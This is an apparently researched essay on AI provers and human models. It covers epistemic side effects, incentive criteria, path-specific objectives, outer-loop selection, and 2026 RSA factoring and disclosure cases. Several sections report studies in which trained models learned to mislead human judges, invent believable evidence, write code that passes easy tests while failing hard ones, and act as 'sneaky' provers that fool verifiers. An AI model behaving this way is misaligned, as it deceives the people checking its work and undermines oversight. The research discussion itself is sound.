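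They give three examples of how such a change can do harm. A system can create false beliefs, leave people ignorant of something they used to know, or reveal a truth that leads them to act badly. Formal tasks can do all three. A theorem's name can wrongly suggest that it settles a famous problem. An agent that reorganises a circuit can leave its engineers unable to say which part does what, even though the circuit still computes the same function. A correct proof that a cipher is weak can help a thief before anyone has replaced the cipher. The specification doesn't cover these effects because it describes only the output.

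Klassen and colleagues tested a remedy in a simulated kitchen. A robot takes utensils from one cupboard and dishes from another to cook a meal, and a person who cannot see inside the cupboards comes in afterwards. A robot that cares only about its own task puts everything away in the nearest cupboard. The person then looks for the dishes in their old place and wastes seven steps. The researchers changed the robot's reward at the end of its task to

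r + 4.01 × E[V(h, s)].

Here r is the robot's ordinary reward, s is the final state of the kitchen, and h is everything the person has observed. V(h, s) measures how well the person will then do, and E is the average over the things the person might want. Including h makes the robot consider the person's beliefs. The new robot spends four extra steps putting each item back where the person expects it.

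In another test, the floor is wet and the robot's shortest path would knock over the warning sign. The new robot walks around the sign. A robot whose reward assumes that the person can see everything knocks it over, because such a person would notice the wet floor anyway. But the person in the experiment cannot see the wet floor and slips.

The method is limited because the researchers wrote the person's possible plans by hand, and because the robot avoids creating a false belief only if the belief would make the person do worse. *Epistemic Side Effects & Avoiding Them (Sometimes)*, an earlier version of the paper by Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, suggests that the robot could instead work out the plans by simulating the person.

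This is a problem for anyone who hopes to build a prover without a human model. To avoid misleading a mathematician in this way, the prover would have to predict what the mathematician already believes and how a comment would change it. The same predictions would also help it mislead the mathematician on purpose. A prover with no human model cannot make these predictions, so people have to decide which names, comments and explanations its readers should see.

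## When readers' reactions shape the system

A system can gain from influencing readers only if their opinions, and not just the checker's result, affect how developers train it or choose between its versions. A flattering comment can then earn reward or make developers more likely to keep the version that wrote it.

Leaving readers' reactions out of the reward removes one reason for a model to mislead them, but its output can still mislead or confuse them. A model trained with a weak automatic test learned to write wrong programs that people accepted, even though no person rated the programs during training. When developers reward only correct answers, the reasoning behind those answers can become too hard for people to follow.

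### Two routes to a reward

Suppose a prover returns a proof with a comment about why the theorem matters. Its developers could reward it by either of these routes:

output → checker → reward

output → reader's belief → reward

On the first route, the comment makes no difference because Lean skips it. On the second, a person reads the proof and the comment and rates them together. People are too slow and expensive to rate every output, so developers usually train a second neural network, called a reward model, to predict the ratings. The reward model inherits people's weaknesses. If people rate confident comments highly, a model that predicts their ratings well will do the same.

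*What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons on training language models, recommends using a program to score answers wherever a task allows it. A program costs almost nothing to run, gives the same score every time, and isn't affected by flattery. But the book adds that such a reward is hard to game only when the program measures what the developers want. No program can measure whether an open-ended answer is helpful, so developers still use reward models for that.

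### The incentive criterion

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, give a precise rule for telling the two routes apart. They draw a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, and mark the system's decision D and its reward U. The system can have an incentive to control some other variable X only if the arrows lead from D through X to U:

D → … → X → … → U

The rule is based on a thought experiment in which the system could use its decision to influence X separately from everything else the decision affects. If this would make no difference to its reward, the system has no incentive to control X.

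Everitt and colleagues' main example is a system that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. The posts affect users' opinions, which affect what they click on, so the system can increase its reward by changing opinions. It might show posts that provoke strong emotions, for instance, if emotional users are easier to predict. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the system instead for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original preferences. The posts may still change users' opinions, but the system would get no reward for changing them.

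The same rule applies to a prover:

| What determines the reward | Path through a reader's belief? |
|---|---|
| Lean's verdict on one proof | No |
| A reader's rating of the proof and comment | Yes: output → belief → rating → reward |
| Lean's verdict, plus a rating of the comment | Yes, through the comment |
| Lean's verdicts on a series of problems that readers choose | Yes: output → belief → next problem → verdict → reward |

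In the last row, a prover that earns reward over the whole series could gain by steering mathematicians towards easier problems. This path is easy to miss because no reader rates anything. Developers can remove it by fixing the list of problems in advance, or by training the prover to maximise its reward on each problem separately.

The rule can show that an incentive is absent but not that one is present, because an arrow means only that one variable may affect another (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021, *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*). The diagram also doesn't show how strong an incentive is, since a rating that decides one reward in a million produces the same arrows as a rating that decides them all. And the rule can give the wrong answer if the diagram leaves out an arrow that nobody thought of.

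The previous section distinguished misleading a reader on purpose from doing so by accident or habit. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) formally defines intention with the same condition: a system intentionally causes an outcome only if a path runs from its decision through that outcome to something it values. A prover that values only whether Lean accepts the current proof therefore can't intend to mislead a reader. But a trained network may not value exactly what its developers rewarded, so a diagram of the reward may not describe its goals.

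Influencing someone's beliefs isn't necessarily bad either. A good teacher succeeds by changing what students believe. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) proved in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* that even assistants that share a person's goals exactly sometimes do best by limiting what the person can see. One reason is that people can make more mistakes when they have more information. An assistant might hide most of a timing report from an engineer because the engineer would choose a better layout from a short summary, but this would also leave the engineer less able to check the assistant's work.

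### Removing a path from the objective

Developers sometimes can't leave people's reactions out of the reward, because those reactions contain information the developers need. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose keeping the reward but ignoring the part that a system earns by changing something "delicate", meaning something that is easy to manipulate and hard to write a good reward for, such as a person's political beliefs. Developers then only have to make sure that the system gains nothing by changing those beliefs, without deciding which beliefs the person ought to have.

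The method works like this:

1. The developers choose the delicate variable Z and a default action, such as doing nothing unusual.
2. They estimate the value Z would have after the default action. Call this Z₀.
3. They score each possible action a as if Z had the value Z₀, whatever a would really do to Z.

The score is therefore U(a, Z₀) instead of U(a, Z(a)), where Z(a) is the value that Z would really take after action a.

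Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that must reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path gives a reward of 1. A short path gives 10, but someone is standing on it beside a river. An ordinary robot pushes the person into the river and collects the 10. The new robot scores every plan as if the person were still on the path, so the short path scores nothing and the robot takes the long one. If the person falls in for some other reason, the robot takes the short path. It responds to changes in the person's position but has no incentive to cause them.

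For a prover, the default action could be to submit the proof without a comment. The developers would then use the rating that the reader would have given to the bare proof, so adding a comment would gain the prover nothing, whether the comment was boastful or honest and helpful. Someone would also have to estimate that rating, which requires a model of the reader in the training process, if not in the prover. Farquhar and colleagues say the obstacles to using their method include the difficulty of observing beliefs and of drawing the right diagram.

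Their method doesn't prevent accidental harm. It is safe only for variables they call "stable", meaning ones that are unlikely to go wrong when nobody is trying to change them. A reader's understanding of a long proof doesn't look very stable, because an outdated comment can mislead a reader even if the prover had no reason to write it. Some proposed oracles avoid the path more drastically, by earning reward only when nobody reads their answers.

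### Independent audits

People usually inspect an AI system's work before relying on it. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant ask how much such an inspection proves. They imagine testing a system that designs public transport on data from made-up cities, including some very strange ones. The designs look sensible, and the system provides measurements and arguments in their favour. The developers must then decide whether to use it for a real city.

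How far the inspectors' verdict can be trusted depends on whether the system can predict what people will approve of. If it knows about transport but not about people, it can't aim to impress the inspectors, so a design that looks good to them probably is good. But if it has learned to predict people's approval, their audit is no longer independent, because they are using the same judgement that the system can predict.

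Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to an exam. A student's score is good evidence of what the student knows if they studied the subject, but weaker evidence if they studied only past exam papers. In the second case, the evidence gets weaker as the score rises.

A formal checker is an unusually independent auditor. Lean applies the same rules to a proof whether or not the prover understands people, so knowledge of human psychology doesn't help an invalid proof pass unless the prover uses it to get someone to change the statement or the checker. The audit argument still applies fully to the decisions that people make themselves, such as whether a theorem is important or which of two acceptable circuits to manufacture.

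### Selection by developers

Leaving human models out of a system doesn't make audits fully independent, as Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge. When an audit reveals a flaw, developers reject the result, debug the system and try again. The auditors will stop objecting whether a change removes the flaw or only makes it harder to see, so repeating this process favours systems that fool the audit.

To see how large the effect can be, suppose developers build 50 versions of a system and reviewers give each one a score equal to its true quality plus its presentation. Quality and presentation are independent and normally distributed with mean 0. The developers keep the highest-scoring version.

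| What the score contains | Average quality of the winner | Average presentation of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Quality only (standard deviation 1) | 2.25 | 0 |
| Quality and presentation (standard deviation 1 each) | 1.59 | 1.59 |
| Quality (1) and presentation (2) | 1.01 | 4.02 |

The highest of 50 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean. When quality and presentation vary equally, their sum has a standard deviation of √2, so the best score averages 2.25 × √2 ≈ 3.18, and each contributes half. In the last row, presentation accounts for four fifths of the variation in the scores and therefore four fifths of the winning score. The developers tested 50 versions, but they could have found one of nearly the same quality by testing three and measuring quality alone, since the best of three averages 0.85 standard deviations above the mean.

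Reviewers may choose one of the 50 versions simply because it ended up with a more confident style than the others. None of the versions needs a model of people for this to happen. Selection can also reward luck, which is how the models in Epoch AI's test got better scores by repeating nearly identical training runs.

The example is mild in one respect, because the winner is still much better than average. The result would be worse if improving a version's presentation required lowering its quality.

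Kumar and Garrabrant think this kind of selection is weaker, and so less worrying, than approval-seeking inside the system. Choosing one version out of 50 supplies at most log₂ 50 ≈ 5.6 bits of information about what reviewers like. A system that models its reviewers can use that model on every output, comparing many possible designs before anyone sees one. Training on ratings also applies more pressure than occasional rejection, because it can adjust the network after each batch of rated outputs, and these adjustments accumulate.

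### How an outer loop changes what a system learns

Selection can also undo a precaution that developers build into training. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* with learners that were meant to optimize only their immediate reward. Such a learner has no incentive to change its surroundings for a later benefit.

In one test, a learner plays a repeated game against its own previous move. Its reward depends on what it did in the last round and what it does now:

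| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current round's reward by 0.5 and lowers the next round's by 1. A learner that optimizes only its current reward should therefore defect every time, even though constant cooperation would earn more overall. Cooperation counts as failure here because it shows that the learner is giving up immediate reward to improve its future circumstances.

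Simple learners passed the test. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop, called population-based training, without changing the game or the reward within it. The loop trains many learners at once and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations, the learners now often cooperated. Those that happened to cooperate were benefiting from their earlier moves when the loop compared them, so it copied them.

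Even without an outer loop, the result depended on the learning method. The common method Q-learning, also set to maximize only immediate reward, settled into cooperating in three of five runs.

The second experiment simulated a news service whose users became more interested in the topics it showed them and visited more often when they were satisfied. Over 20 trials, an outer loop with 20 recommenders made the predictions more accurate, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. The extra change appeared only among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that weaker ones couldn't exploit their influence on users.

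Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent this by constantly moving learners between copies of the environment, so that each learner's investments would benefit a rival. This worked well in the simple tests but not in the news service. Farquhar and colleagues later had more success there with their path-specific method, in which the outer loop scored each recommender as if its choices had not changed users' interests. Interests changed less than under ordinary scoring, and the predictions were about as accurate. Interests still changed somewhat, because even random recommendations affect what users like in this simulation.

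These were small simulations with invented rules for user behavior. They show that an outer loop can reveal an incentive that the inner training had hidden, but not how often this happens in commercial systems. The same structure could easily arise with provers. A company might reward each version only for proofs that Lean accepts, then release the version whose explanations customers like best. If it repeats this for long enough, customers' beliefs will shape the prover even though they never enter its training reward.

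### Human feedback and convincing mistakes

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues measured how the second route affects a model's mistakes. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training on people's ratings. The researchers trained small language models on two tasks. In one, the model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer. In the other, it wrote a program.

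People then judged outputs for 250 questions from each task. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per answer, and ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. They earned more for correct judgements. The table shows the share of wrong outputs they accepted.

| Task | What the training rewarded | Before training | After training |
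|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Predicted approval from people judging the same kind of task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | Predicted approval from users of a general chatbot site | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, human judges approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs, but the outputs were hardly more correct. The judges spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained model and wrote more varied tests for them, so laziness doesn't explain the extra approvals.

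The trained models learned to invent more believable evidence and to argue more consistently for wrong answers. Their programs became harder to read, so the judges had to rely on tests, which the programs were good at passing. In one case, the original model's program passed 58.3% of the full test set but failed the first test a judge tried. The trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the full set but passed every test the judge wrote.

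The programming result complicates the distinction between the two routes. During training, software calculated the reward by running two tests, so the reward did not depend on what any person believed. Wen and colleagues had chosen those tests to imitate what people check, because the students in a pilot study usually tried only a few simple cases. The model got no reward for misleading anyone, but code that passes easy tests and fails hard ones will also get past a person who tries only easy tests. Training a model on tests that cover only what people would check can therefore produce misleading work as a side effect.

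Lean is much stricter than two easy tests, because it checks every step of a proof. Chip design is closer to Wen's experiment. A circuit that an agent has fitted to a limited set of tests may also pass inspection by an engineer who thinks of the same cases.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with reward only for giving the right answer or passing all the tests. These models became more accurate, and people accepted far fewer additional mistakes than after the original training. The programmers judging their output became more confident and better calibrated. On the reading task, the explanations earned no reward, and they were generally unconvincing and left readers unsure.

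The problem was harder to detect than to cause. A method that looks for signs of misbehaviour in a model's internal activity had been almost perfect (99.3% on a standard measure) at detecting flaws that researchers had deliberately trained into a model, but it did little better than chance on the habits these models had learned without anyone intending it.

The models were small and are now old, but *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern. Human-feedback training increased the share of answers with a perfect rating by 48%, to more than 80%. In a simulated marketplace, it also increased all four kinds of misleading language that the study measured: empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements.

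The ratings may be a poor guide even to what the raters themselves want. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often form an opinion on the spot, using cues such as the wording of the question. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether an answer was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. A model trained on the original ratings could learn to provide these cues as well as what people value. Their argument is mainly about value judgements, so it applies more to whether a theorem is interesting than to whether a proof is correct.

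### When only correctness counts

If approval teaches a system to be convincing, developers might prefer to reward only correct answers, but this can make the system's work hard to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics problems, rewarding it only when the final answer was right. The model became very accurate, but it also began to solve each problem in several ways, and its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible.

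The researchers gave participants 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct. Participants did well on the original model's solutions but were slower and less accurate on the trained model's. The decline was greatest on problems the model couldn't solve reliably, where checking matters most.

This seems to conflict with Wen's experiment, in which correctness training made people better at judging programs. A likely explanation is that Wen's tests ran the program itself, whereas Kirchner's reward depended only on the final number and so didn't discourage bad reasoning that led to the right one. A formal proof falls between these cases, because every step has to be valid but the prover isn't rewarded for making the steps easy to follow.

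To restore legibility, Kirchner and colleagues added a much smaller model, the verifier, as a reader and trained it to predict whether a solution was correct. They also trained the larger model to play two roles. As a "helpful" prover, it was rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier rated as correct. As a "sneaky" prover, it was rewarded for wrong solutions that the verifier rated as correct. In each new round, the verifier learned from the misleading solutions of earlier rounds.

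The helpful prover ended up as easy for people to judge as the original model and considerably more accurate, but less accurate than the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this gap a "legibility tax". A verifier with a thousandth of the prover's computing power worked, but one with a ten-thousandth made the training unstable, and one as large as the prover gave poor legibility.

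Under the incentive criterion, this method restores a path from the output, through the verifier's opinion, to the reward. The helpful prover is also rewarded for being correct, which keeps it honest but requires known answers to check against. The sneaky prover has the same path without that restraint, and its mistakes became subtler over the rounds. People also seemed to find them harder to spot, although Kirchner and colleagues warn that this part of the study may have been flawed. So a system can learn to fool people by practising on a small model, without any human feedback.

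Two papers suggest that the underlying problem remains. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) gives a separate model the question and the reasoning, and asks it to predict the answer. As the title indicates, rewarding correct answers doesn't ensure that the reasoning supports those answers or even affects them. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that researchers define legibility differently. Some ask whether a person can follow the reasoning, while Kirchner and colleagues ask whether a weaker verifier can catch mistakes. An explanation might read smoothly and still skip a crucial step that only a stronger model could fill in.

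Provers have one advantage here, because the proof and the explanation can be separate documents. Developers could leave the formal proof unreadable and ask for a readable explanation only when someone wants one. But they would then need a way to judge the explanations, which usually means asking readers.

### Judging results or judging reasoning

In a conversation published in 2021, Garrabrant and Shah both favoured steering AI towards work that requires little understanding of people, such as physics, but they disagreed about how much human feedback the training should include.

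Shah initially thought that what a system learns about depends mostly on its task. On this view, a system that learns physics from human feedback will learn mainly about physics, while one that learns to sell things will learn about people however its developers train it. Garrabrant replied that people who supervise a system also judge how it thinks, so a system learning physics also learns about them.

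Shah accepted this and restated it in terms of results and process. Feedback on results can be fairly independent of people, since a prediction in physics is right or wrong whoever checks it. Feedback on process depends more on people, because nobody has a neat, human-independent account of good reasoning. Shah guessed that process feedback might multiply the human information in a physics system by ten, a number he said he had made up, but add only about 1% to a sales system, which would be full of such information anyway.

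A system that learns only from results has to discover by trial and error how to reason, and it may find a way that gets the right answers in training but that people can't understand or predict. A system that learns from people's judgements of its reasoning is less likely to reason this way, but it also learns about the judges, which makes manipulation harder to detect.

Neither risk is clearly larger, and Garrabrant mainly concluded that researchers should work on both. Shah was more optimistic about oversight and thought that an approach using human feedback was more than a hundred times as likely to work. He agreed that a system kept away from people might be safer while it was only somewhat more capable than humans, but he was much more worried about it at higher levels of ability. If such a system had goals, it would probably seek resources, and it could quickly come to understand the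 people who controlled them without ever having learned to do what people want.

Formal tasks partly avoid this problem, because a program can check some of the process. Lean checks each step of a proof as well as its conclusion, without any information about what people find persuasive. But a system's reasoning also includes the ideas it tried, the reasons it gave up on them and the plan it wrote before starting, which Lean doesn't check.

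*VeriLogic* (2026) describes a training method that extends automatic feedback from a model's proofs to its stated conclusions. The model has to decide whether a claim follows from some premises, and it explores the possible answers separately. Part of its reward depends on whether a proof checker accepts its proofs, and part on whether its stated conclusions agree with those proofs and with its final answer. If the model concludes that a claim follows but has no accepted proof, it loses credit for consistency without anyone having to read its reasoning.

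The method checks only the stated conclusions and the formal proofs, not the individual steps that the model writes in ordinary language, so a model could still reach a correct, proven conclusion with an explanation that makes no sense. Developers who want to reward good explanations still need a person, or a model trained on people's judgements, to assess them.

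## Human decisions about which results to seek and how to use them

Some results affect people without persuading anyone of anything. Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, gives a 270-digit number N and its two prime factors, p and q. Stephen Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, found them with Claude on September 19, 2026. The specification is one line of arithmetic:

p × q = N, where p and q are both greater than 1.

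Anyone can check a proposed factorization of a 1024-bit RSA modulus by multiplying the two primes. The checker accepts only two outputs, which differ only in the order of the primes, so the system's choice between them carries at most one bit. The task's specification also has no gap, unlike the processor specifications that allowed Spectre. Yet the answer matters to everyone who still relies on 1024-bit RSA keys, because it shows how affordable it has become to break one.

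The effect depends on people's choice of problem, their decision to publish the answer, and how the owners of old keys respond.

### Choosing to factor a large number

RSA is a common method of encrypting and signing data. Each user publishes a number N and keeps its two prime factors secret. Anyone who finds the factors can read the user's messages or forge their signature. In 1991, the company RSA Security published a list of such numbers as a challenge. The contest ended long ago and the numbers do not protect anyone's data, but enthusiasts still try to factor the remaining ones, according to Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*

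The public factoring record had stood at 829 bits since 2020. Two factorizations broke it in September 2026, 16 days apart. Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored the 862-bit RSA-260, and Weis then factored the 896-bit RSA-896 on idle GPUs, as Ivezic (2026) reports in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*.

The best known method for numbers of this size, the number field sieve, looks for two squares whose difference is a multiple of N. For N = 91, 10² and 3² work, because 10² − 3² = (10 − 3)(10 + 3) = 7 × 13. For larger numbers, computers collect billions of clues called relations, a step known as sieving, and combine them by solving a very large system of equations.

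Lu's calculation produced 13.85 billion relations and took about 4,900 GPU-days, worth roughly $414,000, according to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*. Lu used an existing algorithm, and Cognition's coding agent, Devin, helped Lu adapt open-source software to run on GPUs, which made sieving about ten times cheaper than the best publicly known result.

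People chose the target, and the agents did not need to know who uses RSA. People attempt such records partly because others can learn from them. Nadia Heninger, a computer scientist on the team that set the 2020 record, told SciTechDaily that regular records are needed to update advice on key sizes.

A standard formula shows how a record leads to such advice. The work that the number field sieve requires grows roughly in proportion to

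exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)).

The table starts from Lu's cost and applies this formula to other sizes. The estimates are rough because the formula leaves out practical problems such as memory.

| Size of N | Work compared with RSA-260 | Cost at Lu's rate |
|---|---|---|
| 862 bits (RSA-260) | 1 | $414,000 |
| 896 bits (RSA-896) | 2.6 | $1.1 million |
| 1024 bits | 80 | $30 million |
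| 2048 bits | 90 billion | $37,000 trillion |

On these figures, a government or a large company could afford to break a 1024-bit key, but nobody could break a 2048-bit key this way.

### Publishing the answer and the method

On September 3, Lu posted a 130-digit number followed by "divides RSA-260". Readers could confirm this with one division, but not tell how Lu had found the number. Lu said, perhaps as a joke, that it took only pencil and paper. Scientific American reported that Lu had apparently not used AI, and guessed that Lu had tried random primes until one worked. That cannot be right, because there are about 3 × 10^127 primes of that length.

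The method mattered more than the factors to people with RSA keys, because a new algorithm might have threatened 2048-bit keys, while a faster version of an old one did not. The checker would have returned 1 in either case. Six days later, Lu published a technical description that settled which kind of method it was.

Publishing a method also helps attackers. In *Large-scale computations for PKC*, Thomé (2024) explains why the developers of the open-source factoring software share it anyway. Other researchers can reproduce the records and reuse the code, and a powerful public tool is a good way to show that some old key sizes are "really truly broken".

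This openness is easy to defend for a challenge number that protects nobody, especially after years of warnings about short keys, but less so for a result that would break a widely used system before anyone could replace it.

### Replacing the keys

The team that factored a 768-bit number in 2009 estimated that factoring a 1024-bit number would be about a thousand times harder. They recommended phasing out 1024-bit keys within three to four years, in a passage Schneier quotes in *768-bit Number Factored*. People who still use 1024-bit keys have had this warning for more than a decade.

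The owner of an old key has less reason than before to assume that nobody would spend $30 million to break it. In November 2026, Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, found cheaper ways to attack 1024-bit keys, as Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*. One of these methods lets an attacker share much of the work across many keys of the same length. It cuts the average cost of each additional key to a thirtieth of the cost with earlier methods, according to *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026).

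Some attacks matter only to owners who use RSA in a particular way. In September, researchers in San Diego and France described a way to forge RSA signatures without factoring N. For a 1024-bit key, this takes about 1,380 CPU-years, while factoring would take half a million to a million, according to Root.cz's *RSA je méně bezpečná, než se myslelo*. But the attacker must first get the key's owner to process billions of numbers the attacker has chosen, without padding, the extra data that most systems add before signing. Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* lists smart cards, security tokens and some privacy services among the systems that use unpadded RSA. A company cannot learn from the mathematics whether its own devices do this.

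Replacing cryptography also takes far longer than Lu's two-week calculation. Many applications and devices come with their own cryptographic code, so organisations have to update each one separately. US federal agencies are already moving to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist both quantum and ordinary computers. Their deadlines run from 2030 for key exchange on the most important systems to 2035 for the rest, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*.

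### Choosing problems and claiming credit

Researchers often choose problems for AI out of convenience. Thomas Bloom began his list of Erdős problems in 2023 for his own use, and AI companies later adopted it as a benchmark. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes a Google DeepMind team whose agent solved 9 of 353 open problems for a few hundred dollars each. The team considered only problems that someone had already written in formal logic, so the people who chose which problems to formalise also influenced which ones the agent tried.

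These solutions affected mathematicians who had no part in the decision. Noga Alon, who has solved dozens of Erdős problems, stopped trying once AI began to solve them, without any AI system having to persuade him. He said that "there is no point anymore".

The choice of problem can also cause disputes over credit. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (Fortnow, 2026) describes how two groups announced results on the Navier–Stokes problem within hours of each other on September 8, 2026. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster posted first, describing his progress with Levent Alpöge and dealings with OpenAI. He and Alpöge had built on a research programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa started. OpenAI then announced a solution to the whole problem, with a complete Lean proof.

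The next day, Fortnow was still trying to understand the events and did not take sides. Some readers were angrier. One anonymous commenter wrote that OpenAI had picked the problem after hearing that people were close to solving it, and another urged researchers to stop giving their ideas to companies' models. These comments are not evidence of what OpenAI knew or used.

Buckmaster's supporters can argue that finding a promising approach is often the hardest part of research, so a company that finishes the work with far more computing power should not get most of the credit. In OpenAI's defence, nobody owns an open problem, mathematicians often choose problems that look ready to be solved, and the company had a complete proof of a result that others were still working towards. Using ideas shared in confidence would be much more serious, but Fortnow's account does not show that this happened.

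Fortnow points out that both groups used Lean as a kind of time-stamp. A group that publishes a checked proof can claim a theorem before writing an explanation that people can follow. The proof shows that the group had a valid argument by the publication date, but not who first had the ideas. This use of Lean also affects when people announce results. Buckmaster had Lean proofs of three results but held back a fourth, about a version of the equations with weaker friction, because its verification was unfinished. If mathematicians come to expect a Lean proof with every claim, groups that can formalise quickly will have an advantage.

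### The usefulness problem

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant raise a problem with their own proposal. Even if a system that does not model people became extremely good at proving theorems or at manufacturing with atomic precision, it would still be unclear how to use this ability to make the future better. Giving everyone, or a few people, access to it would not necessarily produce a future that reflects what they value. Another AI safety researcher, Eliezer Yudkowsky, makes the stronger objection that a prover restricted enough to be safe would be useless.

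Factoring is a small example of Kumar and Garrabrant's problem. The same factoring program can help a bank decide when to replace its keys and help a criminal forge the bank's signature. Making the program faster does not make the first use more likely than the second.

Somebody also has to turn a useful goal into a formal task. Kumar and Garrabrant propose leaving this to people or to systems without human models. Cryptographers have already done much of it for RSA, by turning the question "Is my data safe?" partly into "How hard is it to factor N?" Most political decisions have no comparable formal question. Even for RSA, the formal version leaves out stolen passwords, careless staff and devices that sign without padding.

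Hubinger warns that STEM AI could also lead to a "vulnerable world situation", in which it speeds up AI development without making later systems safer. Chip design could have this effect. Google has already used AlphaChip's layouts in its own AI chips, and a better layout speeds up the training of dangerous systems as much as safe ones.

Hubinger also suggests that the economic benefits of STEM AI might give its developers a large enough lead to invest heavily in making other AI systems safe. Developers could also direct the AI towards technologies that might assist with alignment, such as simulating a whole human brain, though Hubinger is unsure how feasible or helpful this would be.

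Hubinger's claim that STEM AI "can't be used to do alignment work" seems too strong if alignment includes everything that makes AI safer. For example, a prover could verify software that confines another AI system without using any information about people. Kumar and Garrabrant include secure containment among the kinds of safety research that do not require human models. But Hubinger's main concern still holds, because a proof that software confines an AI does not show what the AI should do once people release it. Safety work may also have no buyer, whereas a company can sell faster chips immediately.

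### Asking the AI to foresee harm

One could conclude that an AI system should model people so that it can recognise a dangerous result and warn someone. For factoring, a program would need only a list of the key sizes in use to give a basic warning, such as that a result affects 1024-bit keys. Predicting who would exploit the result, or whether an announcement would cause panic, requires a much better model of people.

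Such a system might notice risks that its developers had missed before anyone saw the result. Kumar and Garrabrant would prefer measures of side effects that do not depend on modelling people, but it is hard to see how one would work here, because printing two 135-digit numbers barely changes the physical world and the harm comes from what people can do with them.

The drawback is that the system would have the knowledge that Kumar and Garrabrant want to keep from it. It would also gain a new way to influence people, because they would rely on it to decide what they should hear. A system that can withhold dangerous results can also withhold inconvenient ones, and its developers might find it hard to tell which it had done. The system could also misjudge which results are dangerous. If it suppressed every advance in factoring, people would not know that their encryption keys were weak, while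 anyone who made the same discovery independently could exploit the weakness.

### Leaving the decision to institutions

The alternative is to let the system search for results while people decide what to publish and when. Security researchers already do this through coordinated disclosure, telling the people who can fix a problem before telling everyone else. In October 2026, an AI scan found a bug that could crash Bitcoin's main software, and developers released a fix before the details became public, according to Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate*.

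Disclosure can also lead people to abandon a weak design before anyone depends on it. In July, Anthropic published improved attacks on a weakened version of the cipher AES and on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme. HAWK's developers withdrew it from the US standards process the next day. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) states that neither attack affected systems in use.

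Review before release can delay publication, as Anthropic's next disclosure shows. Its unreleased models had found a new quantum attack on some of the mathematical problems behind two post-quantum standards. The company shared the findings privately on November 16 and published them on November 30, according to Coin Insider's *Anthropic's AI-Discovered Quantum Attack Poses No Immediate Threat to Current Encryption*. The attack was faster than earlier ones only for keys far larger than those in use. It would need a quantum computer with at least 2^1000 quantum bits, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, according to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026).

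But before the findings were published, an app developer posted that an AI company had reportedly broken 2048-bit RSA, and Elon Musk replied that he had heard the same from a few people. The findings had nothing to do with RSA. Ciaran Martin, formerly of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the companies' silence "a clown show", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies*. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who had received a draft, asked in The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) why it had been left to people like him to reassure the public.

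A public statement that the forthcoming result did not threaten systems in use might have prevented much of the alarm without revealing the attack. Much of the harm in this case therefore came from how Anthropic handled the review. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of 21 independent researchers, advises on how to disclose a break and communicate with those affected. Unlike proving a result, this work requires predicting how people will react.

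Keeping findings secret makes it harder to reassure people. In early December, the US National Security Agency urged operators of national security systems to move to post-quantum cryptography faster. Root.cz reports in *Cloudflare varuje před RSA a eliptickými křivkami, důkazy o prolomení ale chybí* that technology companies had given the government new findings about some existing systems, but the agency did not say which algorithms were affected. A joint statement by US agencies said there was no immediate, widespread threat. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, notes that some people took the advice to mean that all cryptography was broken, others that everything was fine, and others that it depended. Secrecy may delay attackers, but it also makes it harder for owners to know which keys to replace first.

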